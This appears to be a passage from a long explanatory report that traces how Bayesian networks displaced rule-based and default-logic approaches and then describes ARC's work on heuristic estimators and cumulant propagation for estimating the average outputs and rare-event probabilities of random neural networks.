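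By the end of the 1990s, the shift was visible outside specialist meetings. Haddawy (1999), in *Introduction to This Special Issue*, observed that over the previous several years Bayesian methods had become increasingly routine in papers on vision, language processing, robot navigation and planning. He listed seven commercial and 12 free software packages for Bayesian networks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 1995 and soon the standard introduction, also had a chapter on these networks. Liu (1999) summarized it in *Probabilistic Reasoning Systems, Chapter 15*.

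Specialists in uncertainty had taken up Bayesian networks by about 1990, and the rest of AI followed over the next decade. Later tributes describe a faster change. For example, Edge's introduction to Pearl's statement about modelling the disease itself claims that networks "completely overshadowed" rule-based approaches within a few years.

### Two different rivals

In practice, networks replaced rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN. In a passage from his 1988 book, which Nilsson quotes in *Questions and Answers*, Pearl named the two major contenders for handling uncertainty in the 1970s: the certainty factor and the inference network of PROSPECTOR, a program that advised geologists looking for minerals. Neither was a nonmonotonic logic. Default logic was a rival mainly in theory, and a hospital choosing diagnostic software would have compared a network with a program like MYCIN.

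However, simple defaults were common in ordinary software. The programming language Prolog has a built-in form of the closed-world default. In object-oriented languages, a programmer can define how birds move and then override the definition for penguins. Such software doesn't need to search for extensions, so it avoids most of the difficulties of default logic.

Even the two theories were partly about different problems. McCarthy's notes on McDermott describe the difficulties of common-sense reasoning about the physical world. There is no clear boundary around what one is observing, and one usually has neither precise measurements nor a precise theory. Even with the measurements, one could not do the calculations. His example is finding the height of a building by dropping a barometer off the roof and timing the fall. Physics supplies the formula s = ½gt², so a three-second fall means about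 44 metres. But one needs common sense to choose that formula, decide that the watch matters, and ignore everything else about the barometer.

A network can only start after somebody has done this work. Pathfinder's builders had already fixed its lists of diseases and findings when the first patient's tissue arrived, and the program then calculated how probable each disease was. McCarthy also had another reason to use logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that formalizing a reasoning problem helps people understand it, even if the eventual program works in some other way. The same article describes how knowledge representation emerged as a subfield in the 1980s and held regular conferences from 1989, with nonmonotonic logic as a typical topic. So research on default reasoning was becoming better organized while networks were spreading.

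### Which explanations fit the dates

Haddawy calls the Bayesian network the development "most responsible for progress" in practical systems that handle uncertain information. He says it is valuable because it needs fewer numbers, allows efficient local computation, and lets the builder settle the structure before the numbers. Pearl, also quoted by Nilsson, said in 1993 that networks gained acceptance because researchers had turned informal diagrams into mathematically defined objects.

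All of these came from the same small group of people between 1982 and 1988, early enough to explain why the specialists took up networks. Their effects are hard to separate, because everyone who adopted either the independences or the algorithms adopted both.

In 1972 F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds published a test of a simple Bayes program on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. It made the right diagnosis in 91.8 per cent of cases, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The program was fast, took its numbers from patient records and had succeeded on real cases, yet AI researchers went on to build MYCIN with certainty factors. These strengths were therefore not enough by themselves to persuade AI researchers to use probability. The Leeds program had no way to state which findings depended on one another, which is some evidence that explicit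 independence was important to the later shift. The evidence is limited because the program covered only a few diseases and the results appeared in a medical journal, where many AI researchers would not have seen them.

Learning from data came too late to explain the specialists' choice, since Cooper and Herskovits published their method in 1992. It could well explain why others followed. According to Haddawy, finding the probabilities was typically the slowest part of building a network, and learning them had become one of the most active areas of research. Parsons noted that two of the three prize-winning student papers in 1993 were about building networks from data.

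The best-known applications were also fairly late. By 1999, several hundred copies of Intellipath, the commercial successor to Pathfinder, were in use worldwide. Haddawy cites a 1997 evaluation in which pathologists made significantly more correct diagnoses with Intellipath's lymph-node module than without it. This is better evidence of practical value than the ratings of Pathfinder's answers, because it measured the program's effect on its users' diagnoses. At NASA's Mission Control Center, a system called Vista had used networks for several years to advise flight controllers on likely faults in the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. The most widely distributed application was the help system in Microsoft Office 97, better known as the animated paper clip. Such products probably attracted people to networks, but companies also built them because networks had already become respectable.

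Bayesian networks also had allies outside AI. *Decision Analytic Networks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1995 survey, describes networks and influence diagrams as common ground that AI researchers and decision analysts had recently discovered. Statisticians such as Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter contributed major results. Default logic had support from philosophers and logicians, but they were less likely to have patient records or customers.

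The remaining possible explanation is the logics' internal problems. The Association for Computing Machinery, in a tribute quoted by the website AIWS, credits Pearl's 1988 book with having "converted many researchers" from the logical and neural-network communities. Some researchers did change direction. David Poole, for example, had worked on choosing between conflicting defaults in 1985, and by 1991 was publishing on rules with probabilities attached. But the tribute is weak evidence of how many others did the same. The problems of default logic also cannot explain why people stopped using certainty factors, because certainty factors did not have the problem of multiple extensions.

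The dates thus suggest that independence and local algorithms caused the first stage of the shift, among specialists. Learning, applications, outside allies and cheaper computers could all help explain the second stage, but they arrived together in the 1990s, so the record does not show how much each contributed.

### Default rules as a way to find solutions

Default reasoning found its most practical use in a restricted form. In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined the "stable models" of a logic program, which is a list of rules such as

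flies(x) ← bird(x), not abnormal(x)

The arrow means "if", and "not" means that the statement after it is absent from the program's conclusions. To test whether a set M of simple statements is a stable model, we follow three steps:

1. Delete every rule that contains "not s" for some statement s in M.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Derive everything that the resulting rules yield.

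M is a stable model if the result is exactly M. This is Reiter's method of guessing a set of beliefs and checking it, applied to simpler formulas. The rule above corresponds to the default bird(x) : ¬abnormal(x) / flies(x).

Around 1999 several researchers proposed using stable models to solve search problems, an approach called answer set programming. The programmer describes a problem in rules so that each stable model is a solution. Suppose two talks each need one of two rooms. We can write "talk 1 is in room A if it is not in room B" and "talk 1 is in room B if it is not in room A", and do the same for talk 2. The rules in each pair conflict like the two about Nixon, and the four rules together have four stable models, one for each way of assigning the rooms.

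We can forbid two talks in the same room by adding the rule "f if both talks are in room A and not f", where f is a new statement that no other rule can establish, and a matching rule with another new statement for room B. If both talks are in room A, the first rule behaves like the default : ¬a / a, which had no extension, so no stable model puts both talks there. With both rules, two timetables remain. If there were only one room, there would be no stable model, which is correct because the problem would have no solution. Having several extensions or none was a defect in a theory of what to believe, but it is what a programmer wants when searching for solutions.

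Gelfond and colleagues used answer set programming to help Space Shuttle flight controllers plan which valves and switches to operate when parts of the thruster system had failed. Their program looked for a sequence of actions that would still work, whereas Vista, which also dealt with propulsion, estimated which fault was most likely. The Italian port of Gioia Tauro has used answer set programming to assign workers to teams. Spack, a tool that installs scientific software on supercomputers, uses an answer set solver to choose compatible package versions.

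### Rules with probabilities

Other researchers combined rules with probabilities. Haddawy describes work from the early 1990s in which a program built a small network for each question from a knowledge base of general rules with variables and probabilities. This addressed the problem that a basic network about Tweety contains nothing about Polly.

Luc De Raedt and colleagues introduced the language ProbLog in 2007. It attaches probabilities to facts and leaves the rules certain. For the sprinkler example, a ProbLog program would contain the probabilities of rain and of the sprinkler being on, along with the rule that the grass is wet if either occurs. Adding the probabilities of all the combinations of facts from which "wet" follows gives 0.44, as in the earlier network. With variables in the rules, the same few lines cover any number of lawns. Chitta Baral, Gelfond and Nelson Rushton developed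 P-log, which adds probabilities to answer set programs and so allows defaults and probabilities in the same program. Both languages use logic to define the possibilities and probability to weigh them, whereas Cheeseman had argued that probability made the other formalisms unnecessary.

### What networks lost and kept

Bayesian networks later lost ground to neural networks in perception and language. From the 1980s, most speech recognizers used hidden Markov models, a simple kind of Bayesian network in which unobserved states form a chain and each state has an arrow to the sound it produces. Around 2012, neural networks began to replace parts of these recognizers, and they later replaced the chain as well. The same happened in image recognition and translation. Building a Bayesian network by hand requires someone to name the variables, and nobody can list all the variables that link the pixels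 of a photograph to the word "penguin". A neural network learns its own intermediate quantities, but they are hard to interpret.

Networks remain useful when the variables have names and people want to know what would happen if they intervened. Suppose that in the dry half of the year it rains on 10 per cent of days and the sprinkler is on for 60 per cent, and in the wet half it rains on 50 per cent and the sprinkler is on for 10 per cent. Given the season, the two are independent. If we see that the sprinkler is on, this is probably the dry season, and the probability of rain is

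(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

If we choose a day at random and turn on the sprinkler ourselves, we learn nothing about the season, so the probability of rain stays at its overall value of 0.30. Pearl represents the intervention by deleting the arrow from season to sprinkler. The joint distribution alone does not determine which arrow to delete, so this calculation depends on a causal reading of the graph.

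Epidemiologists use such graphs to decide which differences between patients they must adjust for when estimating a treatment's effect. Risk analysts use networks to model rare failures, where there are too few records to learn from and experts must supply some of the numbers. The theory is also still developing, as the 2026 work on d-separation shows.

Recent work also combines each formalism with language models. Zhun Yang, Adam Ishay and Joohyung Lee (2023) had GPT-3 translate passages of text into logical facts, and an answer set program drew conclusions from them. In a second paper that year, they had language models write the answer set rules for solving logic puzzles, and found that most of the errors were simple enough for a person to correct. Nafar and colleagues used language models to supply probabilities for Bayesian networks. With both formalisms, the language model provides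 knowledge that would otherwise come from an expert or programmer, and the older formalism determines what follows from it.

### What it means to have won

Bayesian networks became standard for a fairly specific kind of problem. By the late 1990s, they were the usual choice for someone who had a fixed list of variables and wanted to know how strongly to believe each possibility. The main method they replaced was the certainty factor, which had done the same job with hidden assumptions. Default logic's descendants are still used for problems where the answer is a valid plan or configuration and nobody needs its probability.

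Neither side achieved McCarthy's larger aim of a formal theory of common sense. In his 1986 notes, he wrote that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better approach that was not "just logic in disguise". For everyday questions, large language models now come closer to that description than Bayesian networks ever did. They can usually answer questions about Tweety the penguin, although nobody gave them a default rule or a probability table about birds. But they provide no list of assumptions that someone could inspect and correct, as Henrion's pathologist did when he noticed a missing arrow.

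## Estimating what a computation does by presuming independence

The weights of a large language model define exactly what it computes. In principle, someone with the weights could find out how often it gives a certain kind of output by running it on every possible input, but this would take far too long. Some mathematical questions are similar. The definition of a prime number determines how many pairs of primes below a given limit differ by 2, but if the limit is large enough, nobody can count them. Christiano and colleagues use these "twin primes" as their main example.

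### Counting twin primes without counting

According to the prime number theorem, a random whole number n up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of n + 2. If we presume that the two being prime are independent events, both are prime with probability roughly 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N.

This ignores some relations between x and x + 2, and we can correct the estimate for each one we notice. If x is a prime other than 2, x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number, so we double the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a 2/3 probability of not being a multiple of 3, so if divisibility by 3 were independent for x and x + 2, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 4/9. It is actually 1/3, because this happens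 only when x is one less than a multiple of 3. So we multiply the estimate by 3/4, which makes the total correction 1.5. Doing the same for 5, 7 and all larger primes brings it down to about 1.32. Mathematicians know of no further correction that matters for large N.

Even a good estimate can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the uncorrected formula predicts about one pair of twin primes, but there are four. Missing a relation is more serious. In the earlier case of x and x + 1, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes with probability 1, although 2 and 3 are the only pair. The probabilities in such an argument therefore measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that somebody will notice another relation.

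Christiano and colleagues also apply the presumption outside number theory, to estimate the probability that some 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros. SHA-256 is a function used in cryptography, and its output is 256 bits long. If we treat the output bits as independent coin flips, each input has probability 2^−256 of producing all zeros. There are 2^256 inputs, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. The definition of SHA-256 already determines whether such an input exists, so 0.63 is a best guess for someone who cannot work out the answer.

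In another example, 15 balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions, and we want to estimate the probability that most of them are on the left half 20 seconds later. The positions and velocities of all the balls are 60 numbers, and their joint distribution quickly becomes too complicated to describe. If we presume that the balls are independent, we only have to follow the four numbers for a single ball, and the estimate is very close to 1/2. But this estimate leaves out the case where every ball starts out moving almost straight up and down the table, so that none of them ever crosses the middle or hits another ball. That case is very rare, but over long periods it accounts for most of the remaining bias towards the left.

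### A program that always returns a best guess

A program that checks proofs takes a statement and a proposed proof. It reports that the statement is true, that it is false, or that the proof does not settle the matter. A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π1, ..., πn, and always returns a number:

Ẽ(X, π1, ..., πn)

A heuristic estimator returns a number even if it is given no arguments. It has to accept several arguments at once because a later one can overturn an earlier one, whereas a single valid proof is enough to settle a question.

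Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- **Linearity.** For the same arguments, the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** If there is a proof that X is at least 0, there is a corresponding heuristic argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
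- **Independence of irrelevant arguments.** Adding an argument that has no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X.
- **Invariance to repetition and rearrangement.** Giving the same arguments twice or in another order makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

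The properties about irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence are informal, because nobody has defined precisely what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six properties.

They show that a simple estimator can easily violate linearity. Suppose it uses only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and its estimate is the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated for anyone to prove more than that. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1 and the rest are 0, so they add up to 1. The estimator gives each product the value 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2, when linearity requires them to add up to 1. Presuming that A and B are independent and equally likely to be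 0 or 1 gives each product the value 1/4, for a total of 1.

The list allows a valid argument to make the estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and the estimator initially puts their sum at 0. Someone proves that A is 1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the estimate's error from 1 to 2.

### From means to covariances

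Christiano and colleagues proposed looking for an estimator in a simple setting, Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit takes a list of input bits and combines them through gates such as "and" and "or" to produce a single output bit. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the inputs are fair coin flips.

The simplest method works through the gates in order and presumes that the inputs to each gate are independent. An "and" gate then outputs 1 with the product of its inputs' probabilities. In the paper's small example, the circuit has three input bits, and its last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two "and" gates does. Each "and" gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the estimate is

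(3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64

The true probability is 2/8, because the circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two "and" gates share an input, so they are usually both 1 or both 0. Treating them as independent is the same mistake that Pearl's message passing makes in the wet pavement example, where rain and the sprinkler both depend on the season.

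Information about this one pair of gates is enough to correct the estimate. If the gates were independent, both would be 1 with probability 9/64, but they are both 1 with probability 1/4. The probability that exactly one of them is 1 is therefore 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is the right answer.

A more general method tracks how each pair of values varies together. Christiano and colleagues describe it for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply real numbers and whose inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Suppose x and x′ are two values in the circuit with means m and m′, and y is any other value. The method updates the means and covariances as follows:

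| New value | Its mean | Its covariance with y |
|---|---|---|
| x + x′ | m + m′ | Cov(x, y) + Cov(x′, y) |
| x × x′ | m × m′ + Cov(x, x′) | m′ × Cov(x, y) + m × Cov(x′, y) |

If the program starts with correct means and covariances, everything in this table is exact except the bottom-right entry. The exact covariance for that entry also includes a term for how x, x′ and y vary as a group of three, which the method sets to zero by treating them as jointly Gaussian.

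For example, suppose a circuit computes (z1 + z2) × (1 + z2). Its two factors have means of 0 and 1, so multiplying the means gives 0. But both factors contain z2, which gives them a covariance of 1. Adding this gives an estimate of 1, which is correct.

Tracking every pair in a circuit with n gates takes time proportional to n². Christiano and colleagues therefore let an argument be a list of pairs. The program tracks the covariances of the listed pairs and sets all others to zero. If it receives several arguments, it combines their lists, so repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference. For the product above, a useful argument would list the pair of factors and the earlier pairs needed to compute their covariance.

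### Relations among three or more variables

Some relations among three or more variables do not show up in any pair of them. In an earlier example, a bell rings if two coins match, and each coin is independent of the bell. If heads is 1 and tails is −1, and the bell is 1 when it rings and −1 when it does not, then the bell is the product of the two coins. All three means and all three covariances are 0, but the product of the three variables is always 1.

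Cumulants extend means and covariances to larger groups. For three variables, the third cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is whatever remains of the average product after we account for the means and covariances:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z)

For the coins and the bell, κ is 1. For a larger set of variables, the average of their product is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups, and each term is the product of the groups' cumulants.

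In cumulant propagation, an argument is a list of groups of variables, of any size. The program computes the cumulants of the listed groups from one gate to the next and sets any others it needs to zero. Setting a group's cumulant to zero assumes that its variables have no relation beyond those among its smaller subgroups. This generalizes the presumption of independence, since the cumulant of two variables is their covariance, and a covariance of zero gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Christiano and colleagues say that tracking higher cumulants improved their estimates in practice, but do not report the experiments.

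### A square with a negative average

Cumulant propagation has all six properties except respect for proofs. It can estimate that the square of a real number has a negative average, which is impossible.

Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and nobody has computed Cov(X, Z). Multiplying out the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z)

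Cumulant propagation sets the missing covariance to zero, so its estimate is −1.2.

To see what went wrong, we can divide X into 0.9Y and a remainder U that is uncorrelated with Y, and divide Z into 0.9Y and a remainder V in the same way. Since X has variance 1 and 0.9Y has variance 0.81, U has variance 0.19, and so does V. Then

Cov(X, Z) = 0.81 + Cov(U, V)

U and V each have variance 0.19, so their covariance must be between −0.19 and 0.19. Cov(X, Z) equals 0.81 + Cov(U, V), so it can't be zero and must be between 0.62 and 1.

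| Value of Cov(X, Z) | E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, from cumulant propagation | −1.2 | No |
| 0.6, the value that makes the square average 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.62, the minimum | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.81, from maximum entropy | 0.42 | Yes |
| 1, the maximum | 0.8 | Yes |

Christiano and colleagues reject replacing any negative estimate of a square with 0, because doing so discards the information that went into the estimate and, in a simple version, violates linearity. Here it also gives another impossible answer, because an average of 0 would require Cov(X, Z) to be 0.6.

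Maximum entropy, which earlier helped to choose between distributions for default rules, gives

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.9 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.81

This sets Cov(U, V) to zero, which presumes that the parts of X and Z that Y does not predict are uncorrelated. If the variables are Gaussian, these parts are also independent, so X and Z are conditionally independent given Y. The missing arrow between X and Z in the Bayesian network X → Y → Z represents this conditional independence. The estimate of 0.42 also follows from the graph, since X − 2Y + Z equals −0.2Y + U + V, which has variance 0.04 + 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.42.

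Setting Cov(X, Z) to zero instead makes X and Z independent before we know Y, as they are in the graph X → Y ← Z. In that graph, X and Z would each account for 0.81 of the variance of Y, for a total of 1.62, but Y has a variance of only 1. The two covariances of 0.9 together therefore rule out this graph, though either one alone is consistent with it.

Mathematicians already use both independence and conditional independence informally. Christiano and colleagues quote two rules from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. His basic rule treats events as independent if there is no obvious reason for them to be correlated. If events have an obvious correlation but no other suspected one, his advanced rule treats them as conditionally independent given whatever causes that correlation. Setting the covariance of X and Z to zero applies the basic rule where the advanced one is needed.

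### Why the repair does not solve the general problem

The maximum-entropy formula extends to longer chains. Suppose the variables X₁ to X₅ each have variance 1, each has a covariance of 0.9 with the next, and we want the variance of X₁ − X₂ + X₃ − X₄ + X₅. Setting the unknown covariances to zero gives −2.2. Maximum entropy gives variables two places apart a covariance of 0.9², variables three places apart 0.9³, and so on, which makes the estimate about 1.06. If the known covariances form a chain or any other tree, a program can compute this estimate in time proportional to the number of variables. Pearl's message passing is also fast on trees.

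For other patterns, the program could compute the covariance of every pair, or find the maximum-entropy distribution for the covariances it has. Either method prevents negative estimates for squares when only means and covariances are involved, but takes time proportional to n². Listing a few important pairs was meant to save that time, and Christiano and colleagues did not know a faster method that works for every list.

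Higher cumulants are harder to repair. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, its third and fifth cumulants are 0, and nobody has computed the sixth. If we set the sixth to zero, the estimated average of (100X − X³)² is below −8,000, which is impossible for a square. Maximum entropy does not help, because no distribution with these cumulants has the most entropy. One can always get closer to the entropy of a standard Gaussian by giving X a smaller chance of a more extreme value, and this makes the sixth cumulant grow without limit.

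In other cases, a maximum-entropy distribution exists but may take too much computation to find. For example, the program might be given the joint distribution of each set of five of six variables and have to estimate the average product of all six. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to approximate the maximum-entropy answer in polynomial time. They made finding a better method their research priority.

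### Competing with random sampling

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the more concrete goal of estimating a neural network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation. Before then, ARC had no particular benchmark for deciding whether an estimate was good enough.

The intended use is to find rare but catastrophic behavior. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if its output meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18, so detecting one by running the network on random inputs would take about 10^18 inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the estimates. According to the Alignment Research Center's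 *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the plan is to train a model until the estimated frequency of catastrophe is acceptably low.

ARC conjectures that a suitable estimator exists for every kind of network, an idea it calls the matching sampling principle. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which may be about as long as the weights. Someone also chooses a tolerance ε. The estimator must then meet three conditions:

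1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging that many random outputs.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it derives the estimate from the network's structure.

The explanation could simply contain the right average, which would defeat the purpose. To prevent this, ARC divides the network's input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to give the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and the error condition applies on average over c. A short explanation cannot list the answer for every c. Another version of the principle requires that the explanation can be found during training, in about the same time as the training takes.

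ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a simple argument puts its average output at 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling program would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would estimate it at 100/2^n, because it would include the 100 known outputs and keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs. To reach 1, it would need an explanation of why the network outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues had compared this distinction to the one between reasoning forwards from causes and backwards from effects.

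Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, while a simple argument gives an estimate of 50 per cent. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. The Alignment Research Center argues that a difference too large to be chance must have some structural cause, which an explanation could identify. Several gates might share inputs, for example. Or only the first ten bits might matter, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. An estimator given this fact could check all 1,024 instead of taking 10,000 samples. The argument makes it plausible that an estimator with the right explanation can match sampling, but does not prove it, because there may be structure that no short explanation can describe.

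By the end of 2025, ARC had reported methods that matched sampling on some random problems. One problem was to estimate how likely a random direction is to fall on the correct side of many randomly chosen planes. The method adds the planes one at a time and, after each, replaces the result with its best approximation by a polynomial of limited degree. A generalization of this method estimates how often a random logical formula of a certain type is true.

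### Wide random networks

ARC's most detailed results so far are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. In each hidden layer, an MLP multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights, then applies an activation function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The number n is the network's width. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers networks with random weights, as they are before training. The goal is to estimate a given network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

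Their method is a form of cumulant propagation, and it never runs the network on an input:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no relations with one another.
2. At each table of weights, compute the cumulants of the weighted sums from the cumulants of the numbers going in.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function with polynomials and use these to estimate the new cumulants. Keep those for groups of up to K variables.
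4. After the last layer, return the means.

Random weights make this easier than the general problem, because any two neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related. Their covariance is typically around 1/√n in a network of width n, or 1/16 at a width of 256. The terms the method drops contain higher powers of these covariances, so they shrink quickly as the network gets wider. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, such as a neuron's variance, do not shrink like this, so the method estimates them more accurately. For odd K it also tracks one extra total. Without these two adjustments, the error does not fall as the network gets wider.

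Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the method's average squared error over random networks. Both assume a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. They allow ε to shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

- The basic version achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling up to a constant factor.
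- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a faster version needs time of order only n/ε², an improvement by a factor of n.

The saving comes from storing the cumulants more compactly. For K of 3 or more, the program can store the largest table as n^(K−1) entries instead of n^K. Because of the condition on ε, the second theorem applies only to accurate estimates. At a width of 256, reaching an error of 1/n² by sampling takes about 65,000 random samples, ignoring constant factors.

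Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks, which the theorems do not cover because ReLU is not a polynomial, although they believe they could extend the proofs. They used five sets of random weights, and found the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, their best algorithms beat sampling for budgets that differed by seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. The results for the faster versions depended strongly on the number of layers:

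| Hidden layers (width 256) | Error compared with sampling for the same computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Sampling with more evenly spread inputs, a standard improvement, reduced the error by a factor of between 1 and 10.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where the constant depends on K. This helps to explain why more layers are a problem. Raising K from 3 to 4 at a width of 256 takes roughly 256 times as much computation. With that much more computation, sampling would reduce the error by a factor of 256. With eight layers, the conjectured bound falls by a factor of only 256/8 = 32, before allowing for the change in the constant. A wider network would make up for this, and the theorems imply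 that, at any fixed depth, the method outperforms sampling once the network is wide enough.

The comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding repeated calculations that a better program could avoid. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize it for the hardware. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method needs fewer operations than sampling, but the current program is unlikely to save time.

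### Rare outputs

Sampling is especially poor at estimating the probability of rare events. N samples usually contain no examples of an event much rarer than 1/N, and a single example makes the estimate far too high. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's earlier work on this problem, reports that methods using a network's internal structure outperform simple sampling.

To test their method, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of that input exceeding 3. They tracked cumulants up to K = 3, which took about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Below a probability of 1/5,695, sampling did worse than always guessing zero. The cumulant method had a typical error of less than 30 per cent for probabilities 100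 times lower, or about two in a million. It was more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

This is the most relevant result for predicting catastrophes, but the rare event was only an unusually large number in a random network. A trained network might misbehave because of a specific mechanism it learned, which a method that assumes weak relations between neurons could miss.

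### Trained networks and deeper ones

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network. The formulas show how the estimated error changes with each weight, so a program can adjust the weights to reduce that estimate without drawing samples. They trained an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the weights moved away from their random starting values.

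In a trained network, relations among large groups of neurons can matter more than those among small ones, so an estimator can no longer safely drop the higher cumulants. The Alignment Research Center thinks the estimator would need additional "advice" about which relations to track, and that a program could update this advice at every training step. The Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

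In 2025, ARC began studying trained networks, starting with a very wide network that has one hidden layer and in which only the second set of weights is trained. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work for this network, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Its alternative method approximates the network with a polynomial and takes the polynomial's coefficients as advice. The mean then depends on an infinite sum of terms built from those coefficients, and ARC had only partly worked out how to approximate the sum efficiently. Even for random networks, it is still unknown whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

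In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to improve on its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the contest, which uses random MLPs and is run with the competition platform AIcrowd. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the main phase opened on 18 June with the width still at 256 but the number of layers raised from 8 to 32. The rules on AIcrowd allow any method, including sampling, although the organizers expect the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

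One entry from July, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), used the same fixed set of inputs for every network, spread over a sphere so that averaging over them is exact for polynomials up to degree five. It reports a score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference on 50 public networks, and an unadjusted squared error about 2.7 times lower. These are one contestant's figures and not a final ranking, but they show that well-chosen inputs can still beat random ones on deep networks. The method works by running the network, so it is closer to improved sampling than to the mechanistic estimates ARC is looking for.

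## Comparing heuristic arguments with the two predecessors

Christiano and colleagues compare their proposal with random models of the primes, interactive proofs and methods for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. They do not discuss default logic or Bayesian networks, although an appendix draws an analogy with causal models, which have the same form as Bayesian networks. The parallels below are therefore this report's interpretation of the proposal rather than ARC's.

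### Stating the assumptions

The presumption of independence has the form of a default rule. The estimator treats two quantities as independent unless one of its arguments shows how they are related. It needs no separate approval for each pair, just as a default reasoner assumes that Tweety is a normal bird without being told.

But the rule applies to something that is already a Bayesian network. Gregory Cooper's hardness proof turned a logical formula into a network, and a circuit with random input bits is a network in the same way. Estimating how often the circuit outputs 1 is the same as estimating one probability in that network with no observations.

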